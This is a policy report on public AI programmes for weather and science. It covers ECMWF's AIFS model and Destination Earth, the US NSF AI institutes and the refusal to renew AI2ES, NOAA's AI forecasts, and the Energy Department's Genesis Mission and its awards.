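AIFS was trained on ERA5, a record of past weather that ECMWF produces for Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme. ERA5 is a reanalysis, which means that ECMWF ran one modern forecasting system over decades of old observations to get a consistent, hour-by-hour picture of the whole globe. The system's physics model filled the gaps where there were no instruments, as over much of the ocean, so an AI model trained on ERA5 learns partly from a physics simulation.

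Private firms also train AI weather models on the ERA5 record. According to *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of AI forecasts of the South Asian monsoon, an earlier version of AIFS and Google DeepMind's GraphCast were both trained first on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2018. Nvidia's FourCastNet and Huawei's Pangu-Weather were also trained on ERA5. ECMWF's *Apply AI webinar highlights Europe’s rapid progress on AI for weather prediction* (2026) describes ERA5 as the training corpus for AI weather models in general.

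European taxpayers thus paid for the main data behind American and Chinese products. Google's use of ERA5 leaves just as much for everyone else, though someone who favours "buy European" might still regard it as a gift to competitors. ECMWF also learned from the firms' early models that the method worked, before it had an operational system of its own. Europe got more from ERA5 than its officials could have planned, since they funded it to study the climate and AI forecasting came later.

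ECMWF has also kept its own model, AIFS, open. Anyone can download it, adapt it and use it commercially as long as they credit the source, and the forecasts are free.

### Skill and running cost

ECMWF began running AIFS as a regular service in February 2025. The ensemble followed in July, and the second version replaced it in May 2026. All of them run alongside the physics model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), for which ECMWF (2025) gives the finer grid in this comparison:

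| | Physics ensemble (IFS) | AI ensemble (AIFS version 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid spacing | 9 km | About 31 km |
| Vertical levels | 137 | 14 |
| Range | 15 days | 15 days |
| Number of forecasts | 50 | 51 |
| Starting point | ECMWF's analysis | ECMWF's analysis |

One AIFS square covers about as much ground as twelve IFS squares, so IFS, the physics model, can show more detail in a mountain valley or along a coast. AIFS is often more accurate for the broader pattern. ECMWF's Peter Dueben discussed how AI models have overtaken physics models at medium range, up to about two weeks ahead, in an interview with Ruggieri (2026), *Meteo, l’intelligenza artificiale sta riscrivendo la meteorologia*.

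*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports a gain of about one day over the physics-based IFS for 24-hour rainfall totals, so a five-day AIFS forecast is about as good as a four-day IFS forecast. Across all variables, the updated model's errors were 4–6% smaller than those of the previous AIFS, but the IFS still forecast wind better at an altitude of roughly 20 km. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) compares wave-height forecasts with buoy and satellite readings and finds errors about 10% smaller than those of the physics-based wave model, which is also a gain of about one day.

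These scores depend on the physics-based IFS, because AIFS starts its forecasts from the IFS analysis. A major IFS update that ECMWF prepared for 2026 raised the first AIFS version's errors in air temperature near the ground by up to 20%. Clare and colleagues recovered nearly all the lost accuracy by training the second version on samples of the new analysis, though a small loss remained in the Arctic. A weather service that closed its physics model to save money would also lose the starting point for its AI forecasts. ECMWF is testing a system that might remove this dependence by forecasting directly from observations without an analysis, and has begun to run it in real time.

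Once trained, AIFS produces a ten-day global forecast in minutes and uses about a thousandth of the energy of a conventional system, according to *Beyond Resolution* (2025), a study of weather data for renewable energy in the Alps. Training the ensemble took about a week on 32 specialised chips. If each chip drew one kilowatt, that used about 5.4 megawatt-hours of electricity, roughly what one or two European households use in a year. The estimate excludes cooling, failed experiments and the much larger job of producing ERA5.

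### The promised Earth-system model

AIFS began as a model of the atmosphere, but floods also depend on soil and rivers, and the ocean affects the weather over months. In the Apply AI strategy, the European Commission promised a model of the whole Earth system, trained entirely in the EU's AI Factories. The model would provide local authorities with digital twins of their areas to help them plan for climate risks and manage disasters.

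In late 2026 this model did not yet exist as a single system. ECMWF had built five prototypes, for waves, sea ice, the ocean, land and rivers. Furner, Hahner and colleagues describe them in *Developing the building blocks of a data-driven Earth system model for DestinE*. Each runs separately and takes the weather as an input. The sea-ice model improves most on its physics-based counterpart, with errors about 15–20% smaller by the tenth day. The ocean model is broadly as accurate as the physics-based version if it is given accurate weather.

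That condition makes the next step, coupling, hard. In a coupled system, the ocean model will receive predicted winds, and its errors will feed back into the predicted weather. A prototype that works well with good inputs may drift when its inputs come from other prototypes. ECMWF plans to join the components during the third phase of Destination Earth, and has already added waves and more land data to the operational AIFS.

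The river model is the closest to a public need. Furner and colleagues tested it on the January 2024 floods in Belgium's Luxembourg province, which were of a size expected once in twenty years at the gauge they chose. The model gave a clear flood signal six days before the peak. However, the test was run after the floods had happened, and one success does not show how often the model would raise a false alarm.

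A broader test covered river flows from 2021 to 2024. Hydrologists often score such forecasts with the Kling-Gupta efficiency:

KGE = 1 − √((r − 1)² + (β − 1)² + (γ − 1)²)

Here r is the correlation between forecast and actual flow, β compares their averages, and γ compares how much they vary relative to those averages. A perfect forecast scores 1. The prototype's median score was 0.66, the same as a model would get if its average and variability were right and its correlation were 0.66. Half of the gauges had lower scores, so a flood service would want to know the score for its own river before relying on the model.

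### Who uses the results

Other weather services are the clearest users. Twelve national services, including those of Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom, work with ECMWF to develop Anemoi, the software behind AIFS. Germany used it to build a global model, AICON, and Norway used it to build a regional one, Bris, according to ECMWF (2026). These results are substantial because each service can train a model for its own needs without writing the software from scratch. But the collaboration is wider than Destination Earth, and Anemoi would probably exist without its digital twins.

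In a pilot, Malawi's weather service is testing Norway's model with Forecast-in-a-Box, a package developed under Destination Earth. According to ECMWF's *Forecast-in-a-Box* (2026), the package can run AI forecasts on desktop-like machines. Norway's model was trained on the weather of a very different region, so the partners are first examining how well it transfers to Malawi. They may then train it on local data.

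There is much less evidence that cities, flood agencies and fire services use Destination Earth. ECMWF's announcement of the third phase mentions national and European authorities but names none that has used a twin to make a decision. The technology site Tomorrow's World Today reports that more than 50 groups, from small businesses to universities, use the project's tools. EUMETSAT's programme manager, Lothar Wolf, told the site that one priority for the third phase was to get more institutions to use Destination Earth. The project has been funded for more than four years, so this suggests that public bodies have been slow to adopt it.

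Part of the reason may be that a public body needs staff and money to change how it works. Under Copernicus, for example, Portugal's weather institute received about €197,000 to build climate data into its existing operations, according to ECMWF's contract list. A town council with no climate scientist would need at least as much help. The Commission is using research grants to involve more organisations, and in a call for 2027 it asks applicants to show a credible path to working with ECMWF, ESA and EUMETSAT.

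No independent evaluation of Destination Earth's effect on public decisions seems to have appeared by late 2026. EU law requires an interim evaluation of the Digital Europe programme, but Destination Earth accounts for only about 6% of that programme's €8.16 billion. A useful study would be fairly simple to design. For two or three winters, flood agencies could record the warnings they would issue with and without the extreme-weather twin, then count the floods they predicted, the false alarms and the extra hours of warning. The climate twin is harder to judge, because a city that raises its flood walls today may not learn for decades whether it chose the right height.

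### Better forecasts and lower emissions

Climate policy has two main aims. Adaptation reduces the harm from a changing climate, for example through flood walls or heatwave warnings, while mitigation reduces the greenhouse gas emissions that cause the change. Destination Earth mostly serves adaptation, because forecasting a heatwave can save lives but doesn't reduce emissions.

ESA's *Destination Earth* connects the project to both aims and to the EU's goal of carbon neutrality by 2050. The project could plausibly help reduce emissions if grid operators used more accurate next-day wind forecasts to keep fewer gas plants running in reserve, or if governments used the climate twin to compare the effects of different policies. In both cases, the reduction depends on what others do with the information, so a ministry that counted the whole €500 million as spending on emission cuts would be misleading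 the public.

The computing also produces emissions. An AIFS forecast uses a thousandth of the energy of a physics forecast, but ECMWF runs the AI forecasts in addition to the physics ones. If a physics forecast takes 1,000 units of energy and an AI forecast takes 1, running both takes 1,001. Forecasts that use less energy also encourage people to make more of them. On 4 December 2026, ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) announced experimental AI forecasts for up to six weeks ahead.

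The twins need far more computing than AIFS, because they simulate decades of weather on a fine grid. They run on supercomputers in Finland, Spain, Italy and Luxembourg, and their emissions depend heavily on how each country generates its electricity. The Commission acknowledges in the Apply AI strategy that advanced AI uses a lot of energy, and plans to request a common standard for reporting that use. The standard will cover AI systems, so it may not cover the physics simulations that make up most of Destination Earth's computing.

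## The US National Science Foundation's AI institutes

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has led the National AI Research Institutes programme since 2020. One of the first institutes, AI2ES, was a group of seven universities that worked on AI for weather and climate with a five-year federal grant. The government declined to renew the grant in 2025. Europe, by contrast, develops its public AI weather models at ECMWF, a permanent body with its own staff.

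### Grants, themes and partners

Each institute is a group of universities that share a grant of about $20 million over five years. An even split among seven members would give each about $570,000 a year. In the first round, NSF put more than $100 million into five institutes, according to the McGovern Institute's *National Science Foundation announces MIT-led Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions*. NSF added eleven more in 2021, and the network had 29 by 2025.

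Congress set the terms for the institutes in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. According to the National Science and Technology Council's *FY2025 National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* (2024), the act requires institutes to bring public and private partners together, address the ethical and safety implications of AI, and help train a workforce. An institute can work on one sector, such as health or farming, or on a problem common to many sectors. The programme is therefore not limited to AI for good, and a team that improves factory scheduling is as eligible as one that predicts floods.

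NSF sets themes in its calls for proposals, and other agencies and companies pay for some of the institutes. The Agriculture Department covers the federal cost of one on farm labour, water and weather. Amazon and Google share the cost of another, on AI that helps care for older people. Nextgov's *NSF Adds 11 New AI Research Institutes to Its Collaborative, Nationwide Network* (2021) lists Intel and the Department of Homeland Security among the funders of the 2021 round. A partner brings money and may be the first to use the research, but it will tend to fund research it already wants.

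Federal agencies spent an estimated $118.5 million on the institutes in 2023 and $69 million in 2024, and expected to spend $72.3 million in 2025. These totals don't reliably show whether support is rising or falling, because agencies pay in uneven instalments. The Agriculture Department, for example, gave one new institute $8 million in 2023, planned no funding for 2024 and requested $4 million for 2025. NSF invests over $700 million a year in AI of all kinds, according to its web page *Super Intelligence*, which it renamed after a September 2026 executive order adopted that term for AI.

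In its first calls for proposals, NSF made no commitment to fund institutes after their fifth year, but it later let them compete for a second grant. Outside experts review each renewal proposal and may see the institute's annual evaluation reports, according to *NSF Renewed Two AI Institutes and Let a Third Die* (2026), an article by Granted, a company that sells grant-writing software.

### The themes of 2023 and 2025

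In 2023 NSF and its partners announced $140 million for seven institutes. In July 2025 NSF announced $100 million, with contributions from Capital One and Intel, for five institutes and a hub that connects the network.

| Subject | 2023 round | July 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | Farms and forests (Minnesota) | None |
| Health | Decisions in disasters and public health (Carnegie Mellon) | Drugs and other molecules (Illinois); AI assistants, with mental health as a theme (Brown) |
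| Education | Persistence and collaboration (Illinois); speech and language screening (Buffalo) | AI partners for groups of pupils (Colorado) |
| Trust and security | Trustworthy AI (Maryland); cyber defence (Santa Barbara) | None |
| Other science | AI and the brain (Columbia) | Materials (Cornell); foundations of machine learning (Texas) |

The tone of the announcements changed greatly. In 2023 the White House science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, spoke of challenges "from climate change to health" and of protecting people's safety and rights. The 2025 announcement does not mention climate and links the awards to a national effort to sustain American dominance in AI.

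The institutes' subjects changed less than they appear to in the table. Three of the five institutes in the 2025 round (Illinois, Colorado and Texas) date from 2020 and were starting a second grant, so their subjects predate both announcements. Only the Cornell and Brown institutes were new. Granted reports that the latest call for new institutes, NSF 23-610, covered the 2024 and 2025 competitions. The number indicates that NSF issued the call in 2023, when Joe Biden was president. If so, Trump's officials inherited the themes and mainly influenced which proposals won and how NSF presented them. The new materials institute even lists sustainability among its aims.

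The money for the 2023 climate award also came from outside NSF's budget. The Agriculture Department funded the Minnesota institute, which aimed to measure greenhouse gases on farms and in forests and make it cheaper to account for the carbon they store. A future climate theme might therefore depend as much on the department as on NSF.

### What AI2ES did

The institute's full name was the NSF AI Institute for Research on Trustworthy AI in Weather, Climate, and Coastal Oceanography. The University of Oklahoma led it, and its director was Amy McGovern, a meteorologist with a doctorate in AI.

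One of its systems protects sea turtles off Corpus Christi, Texas. When the water turns unusually cold in winter, turtles stop moving and float to the surface, where boats can hit them. The AI system predicts when this will happen, so officials know when to close the bay to boats and rescuers when to go out. McGovern said in *The federal government ends funding for an ambitious AI project* (Riddle, 2025) that the forecasts save hundreds of thousands of dollars by shortening the closures. Other projects covered hail, hurricanes and poor visibility for drivers and pilots.

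The institute also studied whether forecasters would understand and trust AI products. A forecaster who gets an unexplained tornado alert from a new system has to decide within minutes whether to warn the public. A more accurate model is of little use if forecasters ignore it, and it can do harm if they follow it when it is wrong.

The grant also paid for training. At Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, one of the seven members, it supported roughly 50 students, who gave more than 100 presentations as lead authors. Ten of the students had come from a community college. Philippe Tissot, who led the work there, said in FedScoop's *An AI weather lab lost NSF funding* that large grants of this kind usually go to bigger universities. Corpus Christi was the only university outside the top research tier to co-lead one of the first institutes.

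### The refusal

In June 2025 NSF emailed McGovern to refuse the renewal. AI2ES had received about $20 million and had hoped for $20 million more. NSF gave it one more year to spend what remained of the first grant.

McGovern said the decision "destroys AI2ES" because researchers at seven universities would stop working together and small grants to one or two people could not replace that collaboration. NSF also funds AI for weather through smaller grants. In 2024 it chose 25 projects on AI and the geosciences for a total of just over $20 million, according to UCAR's *NSF NCAR project will use AI models to predict storm evolution* (2024). The total is about as much as AI2ES received, but the grants average some $800,000 each. A grant of that size can pay for a better storm model, but it is less likely to pay for a computer scientist, a social scientist and a coastal manager to work on the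 same warning system for five years.

NSF gave no public reason for the cut. A spokesperson thanked the early institutes for their work, called the programme "a key part" of the administration's AI strategy, and said that more awards were possible if Congress provided the money. A few months later, NPR asked the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget, about the cut. OMB replied that the programme had "wasted taxpayer funds to place climate change hysteria in AI models".

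### Whether climate politics decided it

OMB's reply is the best evidence that politics influenced the decision, but it came afterward and from a different agency. OMB may have told NSF to refuse the renewal, or it may have defended a decision NSF made for other reasons. OMB's description also does not fit the institute's work well, since forecasting hail or cold water does not depend on any view of climate policy.

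The record of renewals gives some support to the political explanation:

| Institute's subject | Began | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations of machine learning | 2020 | Renewed July 2025 |
| AI in school classrooms | 2020 | Renewed July 2025 |
| Molecule discovery | 2020 | Renewed July 2025 |
| Physics | 2020 | Renewed June 2026 |
| Weather, climate and coasts (AI2ES) | 2020 | Refused June 2025 |
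| Optimization | 2021 | Renewed September 2026 |
| Adult learning | 2021 | Renewed October 2026 |
| Dynamic systems, such as airflow | 2021 | Renewed October 2026 |

Of the five institutes that NSF funded in the first round, only AI2ES, the one with "climate" in its name, lost its funding. This is only suggestive, because a random choice among the five would have had a one-in-five chance of picking AI2ES.

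A shortage of money is another possible cause. Kevin Johnson, who had recently left NSF, told Riddle that the refusal looked like preparation for a smaller budget, and that the threat of cuts had made programme officers hold back. This could explain why NSF refused someone in June 2025, but not why it chose AI2ES. The explanation also became less convincing in 2026, when NSF found money for other institutes. The physics institute's yearly funding rose from $4 million to $4.98 million (MIT News, *NSF renews support for MIT-led AI and physics institute*). The adult learning institute received $18.4 million (Johnson, 2026, *$18.4M NSF Renewal Expands AI-ALOE's Mission*), and the dynamic systems institute received $20 million (University of Hawaiʻi News, 2026, *$20M grant renews UH role in AI research to improve engineering design*), as did the optimization institute (Granted). NSF also started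 a new institute on rehabilitation and health care with $21.5 million (University of Florida, 2026, *UF researchers join new NSF-funded AI institute to transform rehabilitation*). The five awards total about $105 million over five years.

Reviewers may also have thought AI2ES's proposal weaker than the others. NSF keeps individual reviews confidential, so outsiders can compare only what the institutes report about themselves. The adult learning institute reports more than 50,000 learners in over 500 courses, and the classroom institute more than 6,000 pupils and educators. Those figures count the people who used the tools but don't show whether they learned more. AI2ES's record looks at least as practical. NSF had listed the institute among its "successes" in slides on AI research, which makes a purely scientific reason for the refusal harder to believe, though a team with a good first project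 can still write a poor second proposal.

LEAP, a centre at Columbia University that appeared on the same slides, is the strongest evidence that climate research was not banned. It combines AI with physics to improve long-term climate projections, which is closer to the politically disputed subject than anything in the turtle project. NSF started it in 2021 with $25 million under a different programme and renewed it in 2026. The renewal announcement, Columbia Engineering's *Five More Years* (2026), mostly uses "Earth system" for what the centre models, although it also mentions lectures on "Climate Data Science". More careful wording may have helped LEAP, or officials may have had different priorities a year later.

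The Minnesota institute began as AI-CLIMATE but now calls itself AI-LEAF and describes its task as curbing the effects of "weather extremes". A July 2024 copy of the University of Minnesota's *AI-LEAF Institute* already has the new name, so the renaming was not a response to the Trump administration that took office in January 2025.

In December 2025 OMB's director, Russell Vought, announced that the administration would break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado, which NSF funds. AIP's *The Week of Dec 22, 2025* (2025) quotes Vought calling it "one of the largest sources of climate alarmism in the country". In *Intent to restructure critical weather science infrastructure*, NSF promised to keep supporting weather modelling while it looked for other organisations to run parts of the centre. By 2026 opponents had sued. According to AIP, their lawsuit cites a whistleblower's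 complaint that officials were discussing transferring one programme to a private company before NSF had formally reviewed any proposals.

The evidence makes it likely that climate politics counted against AI2ES. Establishing whether it was decisive would require publishing the reviewers' scores and any messages between OMB and NSF from before June 2025. High scores followed by an instruction from OMB would show that it was decisive, while low scores with no such instruction would show that it was not.

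### The AI Action Plan and the terminated grants

In July 2025, a month after the refusal, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which strongly supports AI in science. According to AIP, NSF and the chip company Nvidia then agreed to fund open AI models trained on scientific data, as the plan had recommended, in a project led by the Allen Institute for AI. The plan also recommended that the government's standards agency remove references to climate change from its guidance on AI risks. A research group using AI to study weather and climate was therefore working on a subject the administration wanted to play down, even though it wanted to expand AI in science.

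NSF also terminated awards that did not fit the new priorities it announced in April 2025, including awards for work on diversity, environmental justice and misinformation. It would not hear appeals, reasoning that it had not accused the researchers of wrongdoing and so there was nothing to dispute (NSF 2025). In June, a federal court in California ordered NSF to reinstate some of the awards.

AI2ES received its full first grant, so it does not count as one of these terminations. The distinction matters legally because a university can argue that the government broke a commitment by ending a signed award, but has a much weaker argument if it only hoped for a renewal. NSF also excused researchers on the terminated grants from filing final reports, so taxpayers may never learn what the researchers found with the money already spent.

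### Budgets proposed and enacted

President Trump proposed cutting NSF's 2026 budget by more than half, but Congress enacted a budget only 3% below the 2025 level (van Deelen, 2026). Congress also directed that no directorate, one of NSF's main divisions, should lose more than 5% compared with 2024. For 2027, the president again asked Congress to cut NSF's research budget by more than half. Like the 2026 request, this one was not legally binding, but Johnson's account shows that a request can change what officials do before Congress votes on it.

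Researchers may not get the money even after Congress enacts a budget. On 18 June 2026, managers in one part of the mathematics and physical sciences directorate learned from a memo that their budget for the year was $78 million (30%) below the 2025 figure of $260 million. They were instructed to withdraw awards they had already recommended and not to tell the applicants. The biology directorate lost $200 million. That exceeds Congress's 5% limit, because $200 million is 5% of $4 billion and the directorate's budget is far smaller.

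Grant Witness, a project that tracks federal research grants, counted an eighth as many new NSF grants in 2026 as in 2025. The figures probably cover all of 2025 but only part of 2026. Even allowing for that, the drop is steep.

### X-Labs and computing hubs

Anonymous sources told the journal *Science* they suspected that NSF had made the June cuts to free money for X-Labs, a $1.5 billion initiative that the agency announced in May 2026. X-Labs will fund independent teams of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs to work on problems that suit neither a university department nor a company. The $1.5 billion would pay for 75 AI institutes at $20 million each. The suspicion is unconfirmed but plausible, because the 2026 budget contained nothing for X-Labs and NSF had to find money for the first payments elsewhere.

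The case for the new programme is reasonable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* (2026) compares X-Labs to focused research organisations, which are teams set up to build something a whole field can use, such as a large, well-checked dataset. A professor who spends five years on a dataset like this may have few papers to show for it, and a company may be unable to charge for it. A dedicated team avoids both problems. However, such teams supplement ordinary grants, and if NSF pays for them by withdrawing hundreds of small awards, it will lose some of the early research they build on.

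X-Labs is part of NSF's technology and partnerships directorate, according to *A New Model for Science Funding* (Ruiz, 2026). Its topics include AI for physical systems, for which NSF has invited proposals. A weather team might be able to apply under that topic, but it would compete with robotics and manufacturing teams, and the teams that used to meet at AI2ES would first have to form a new organisation.

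In 2026 NSF also announced $100 million for up to ten regional computing hubs, the same amount it gave the 2025 round of institutes. States, universities, companies and charities will supply much of the computing power, while NSF pays for coordination, technical staff and training. The hubs will support the Genesis Mission, a White House effort to use AI in science. They have no health or climate target of their own, so their effect on either field will depend on who applies for computing time and who allocates it.

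Granted found no open call for new institutes in September 2026. The rehabilitation institute still started that year, although it may have applied under the last call. Until NSF publishes another call, a group that wants to set up an institute for flood warnings, for example, cannot apply to the program.

### AI forecasting at NOAA

In December 2025 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), whose National Weather Service issues US forecasts and warnings, began running its own global AI forecasts alongside its physics models. NOAA adapted Google DeepMind's GraphCast and trained it further on its own data. GraphCast was originally trained on ERA5, so NOAA now relies partly on European data.

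Global AI models cannot yet replace the research AI2ES did on local hazards. Conventional models built for detailed local prediction gave the most accurate forecasts of the deadly Texas floods in July 2025. Scientific American's *AI Couldn't Forecast the Texas Floods* (2025) quotes the climate scientist Daniel Swain as saying that the new AI models missed the event too. One flood is not enough to judge a method, but events like this are when people most need a warning.

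Alan Gerard, a retired NOAA meteorologist who first reported the refusal, says NOAA would struggle to replace the institute on its own. While he worked there, staff discussed bringing AI2ES into the programme where forecasters test new tools for dangerous weather. He now expects NOAA to rely more on private companies. These companies have built excellent models, but they have little reason to spend years studying stranded turtles or how county forecasters interpret tornado alerts.

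The administration also asked Congress to close NOAA's research office, but Congress did not enact the proposal. Michael Kratsios, the administration's science adviser, told senators that AI would help keep American forecasting among the best in the world.

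## The Genesis Mission at the US Department of Energy

The Genesis Mission, which NSF's regional computing hubs will support, is the Trump administration's main programme for using AI in science. President Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025 and put the Department of Energy (DOE) in charge. DOE is responsible for energy policy, the country's nuclear weapons and 17 national laboratories, which run some of the world's fastest supercomputers.

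The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), makes the work subject to available appropriations, so DOE had to start with funds that Congress had already provided.

DOE introduced the mission's best-known aim, to double the productivity of American research within a decade, in the press release *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). The order, issued the same day, does not include this aim.

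### The shared platform

Trump ordered the energy secretary to build an American Science and Security Platform that connects supercomputers, federal data, AI models and robotic laboratories. For example, a team looking for a better battery material could use an AI model trained on earlier experiments to suggest thousands of candidates. Simulations on a supercomputer would rule out most of them, and a robotic laboratory would make and test the rest. The results would go back into the model so that it could suggest better candidates.

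DOE hopes that such loops will cut the time to a solution from years to months, according to its *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges Team*. The gain depends on the slowest step. If design and testing each take 12 months and AI cuts design to one month, the project takes 13 months instead of 24. The remaining testing time is a good reason to include robotic laboratories in the platform.

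In December 2025 DOE announced over $320 million to begin building the platform, according to its *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025). *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the US science policy think tank IFP, explains that most of the mission's early funding came from DOE's regular budget. Much of the funding is therefore mobilised from existing budgets, as with the EU's Apply AI strategy. Some came from the 2025 tax and spending law, which gave DOE $150 million for civilian AI in science and its nuclear weapons agency $115 million.

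Trump's budget request for 2027 included $1.2 billion for a new DOE office of AI and quantum computing that would support the Genesis Mission. By early July 2026, a House committee had passed a bill without that money, and the Senate had not decided.

In July 2026, the White House announced a much larger total of more than $5 billion and extended the programme to more than 15 agencies (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). The announcement does not separate new money from existing budgets. The total includes $400 million over four years from NSF for 20 automated laboratories, according to Mark Skinner of SSTI, an organisation that follows US innovation policy.

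Companies and other partners have promised more than $800 million on top of this, according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025). At least 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, had signed agreements with DOE by the time of IFP's analysis. DOE expects members of its industry and academic consortium to contribute resources such as computing power and expertise in exchange for access to its data and facilities.

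IFP argues that DOE should decide whether the platform or the list of scientific challenges comes first, because each needs a different kind of organisation. The case for the platform is strongest for data. Brookhaven National Laboratory began a collection of protein structures that became the Protein Data Bank, which Google DeepMind later used to train AlphaFold, its Nobel Prize-winning model. Like Europe's ERA5 weather record, the collection proved most valuable for a use its first funders did not have in mind.

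### What the 26 challenges cover

In February 2026 the Department of Energy published 26 challenges for the mission in *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*. The table below counts each challenge once, based on its title and the paragraph that states the problem, not on side benefits mentioned later.

| Main subject | Number | Challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 0 | None |
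| Climate | 0 | None |
| Energy supply | 4 | Nuclear power; fusion; the grid; underground energy |
| Basic science and research tools | 7 | Quantum algorithms; quantum systems; autonomous laboratories; materials; particle accelerators; fundamental physics; water prediction |
| Nuclear security | 8 | Weapons materials; weapons design and production; experiments; historic data; safety reviews; emergency response; non-proliferation; tracing nuclear material |
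| Industry, buildings and clean-up | 7 | Manufacturing; buildings; biotechnology; critical minerals; microelectronics; data centres; nuclear waste |

Some of these choices are debatable. Water prediction could count as energy supply, because DOE wants to know how much water will be available for producing energy, and IFP puts critical minerals under national security. Moving either one would not change the two zeros.

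Under a looser rule that counted any mention of a benefit, some challenges would qualify as health challenges, since DOE says that better particle accelerators could help diagnose and treat disease. There would still be no climate challenges, and the word "climate" does not appear in any of the 26 descriptions. None of the challenges is about wind or solar power either.

The mission expanded into health in July 2026, when the White House added challenges on chronic disease, childhood cancer, drug discovery and veterans' care. Departments other than Energy lead most of that work. The number of challenges rose to 33, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026), but the White House's list still had no challenge named for climate.

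Trump's order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project. IFP points out that the Manhattan Project had one goal, while the Genesis Mission has 26 challenges, and recommends choosing a handful with measurable results. It acknowledges that DOE might resist because each laboratory works on different subjects and members of Congress may oppose a programme that leaves out the laboratory in their state. Most of the challenges grew out of the laboratories' existing projects, which may partly explain why the list is so long.

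### The $293 million call

DOE opened its main call for proposals in March 2026 with $293.76 million. The call covered 17 of the 26 challenges and left out the one on buildings and all eight on nuclear security. It also included four general topics, among them cybersecurity and AI for scientific reasoning.

Teams could apply for either of two kinds of award, described in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026) and in its answers to applicants' questions:

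| | Phase I | Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| Usual size | $500,000–$750,000 | $6–15 million |
| Length | Nine months | Three years |
| Purpose | Test whether AI improves a way of doing research | Develop a promising approach with a large team |
| Required partners | Two of three groups: national laboratories; companies; universities, non-profits and others | At least one national laboratory and one company |

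DOE based the size of Phase II awards on Phase I. A nine-month Phase I award of $500,000 to $750,000 works out to about $670,000 to $1 million a year. A Phase II team gets three to five times as much, or $2–5 million a year.

A university or non-profit can lead a Phase I or Phase II project, but it needs a laboratory or a company as a partner for Phase I and both for Phase II. A laboratory and a company can apply for Phase II without a university, although DOE strongly encourages them to include one.

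The company does not have to take federal money as long as it makes a defined intellectual contribution. If it does, companies together should receive no more than about 20% of the requested budget, and at least 20% of the cost of the research must come from non-federal sources, according to the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026). In a project that asks DOE for $10 million, companies could receive about $2 million, and the team would have to find $2.5 million elsewhere, for a total of $12.5 million. For demonstration and commercial work, the non-federal share rises to half.

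These terms suit a university that works on something a company hopes to sell, such as a fusion magnet or a way to refine rare metals. A team that wants to forecast groundwater for poor rural counties has less to offer a company, because the counties may not be able to afford the forecasts.

According to Mississippi State University's *The Genesis Mission*, a university can lead only one application in each of about 99 focus areas, which are subdivisions of the topics. If two groups on the same campus want to lead bids in the same focus area, the university has to choose between them.

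The nine-month limit favours teams that already have staff and data. A university can easily spend several months hiring a researcher. DOE decides after six months whether a project is eligible for Phase II, and an extension can add up to three months. DOE expects only a small fraction of Phase I teams to win the larger award. The others will lose their funding, which is especially hard on a small non-profit with no other money for its staff. Even a successful team depends on Congress to fund the next round.

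### The awards

DOE received more than 5,000 applications, according to UT Austin's *Department of Energy’s New AI-for-Science ‘Genesis Mission’ Awards Funding*. In July 2026 it selected 278 projects, or fewer than 6% of the applications. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) divides them by the type of institution in the lead:

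| Lead institution | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 168 | 60% |
| National laboratories | 87 | 31% |
| Companies | 19 | 7% |
| Non-profits | 4 | 1% |

The partnership rules brought in many companies without keeping universities out. Participants included 157 companies, 142 universities and 13 non-profits. In the Department of Energy's (2026) award list, no health or environmental charity leads a project, but the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit that works for the electricity industry, leads three.

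The largest award is $60 million over three years for Prometheus, a nuclear energy project led by Idaho National Laboratory. It aims to halve both the time needed to develop a reactor and the cost of running one. The award is four times the usual Phase II maximum of $15 million, which was possible because DOE had clarified in April that budgets could fall outside the usual range.

In October DOE announced twelve more Phase II awards, worth $159 million, and six more Phase I awards. Universities lead at least half of the twelve. The subjects include RNA, enzymes, microchips and particle physics. DOE announced on the same day $96 million for early-career researchers, as Graham reported in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026).

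The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives a first-year total of 297 projects, but the two rounds add up to 296. The July list has the announced 278 entries, so the extra project does not come from there. DOE has not explained the discrepancy.

DOE has not published a total value for the July awards either, but the usual award sizes allow an estimate. If Prometheus was the only Phase II project in July, the two rounds include 283 Phase I awards, worth $142 million to $212 million. Adding $60 million for Prometheus and $159 million for the October projects brings the estimated total to $361 million to $431 million, well above the $293.76 million in the call.

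The likely explanation is that the call covers only money already available, while the Phase II awards run for three years. One year of those awards costs about $73 million. Adding the Phase I projects brings the total to between $215 million and $285 million, which fits within the call. The remaining $146 million for Phase II would then depend on later decisions by Congress. DOE could also still withdraw any of the July selections during negotiations.

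### Low-carbon energy without a climate label

At least 14 project titles in the July list mention fusion, at least seven concern the electricity grid, and three are about geothermal power, which uses underground heat. No title contains the word "climate". The October awards include a digital twin of the experimental fusion machine SPARC and an AI system for managing geothermal reservoirs. All of these projects could help reduce emissions, depending on what the technology replaces.

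Geothermal power has the clearest potential benefit. A 100-megawatt plant that runs 90% of the time produces about 790,000 megawatt-hours a year. If it replaces a gas plant that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, it avoids about 315,000 tonnes a year. It avoids no emissions if it only powers a new data centre that would not have been built without it.

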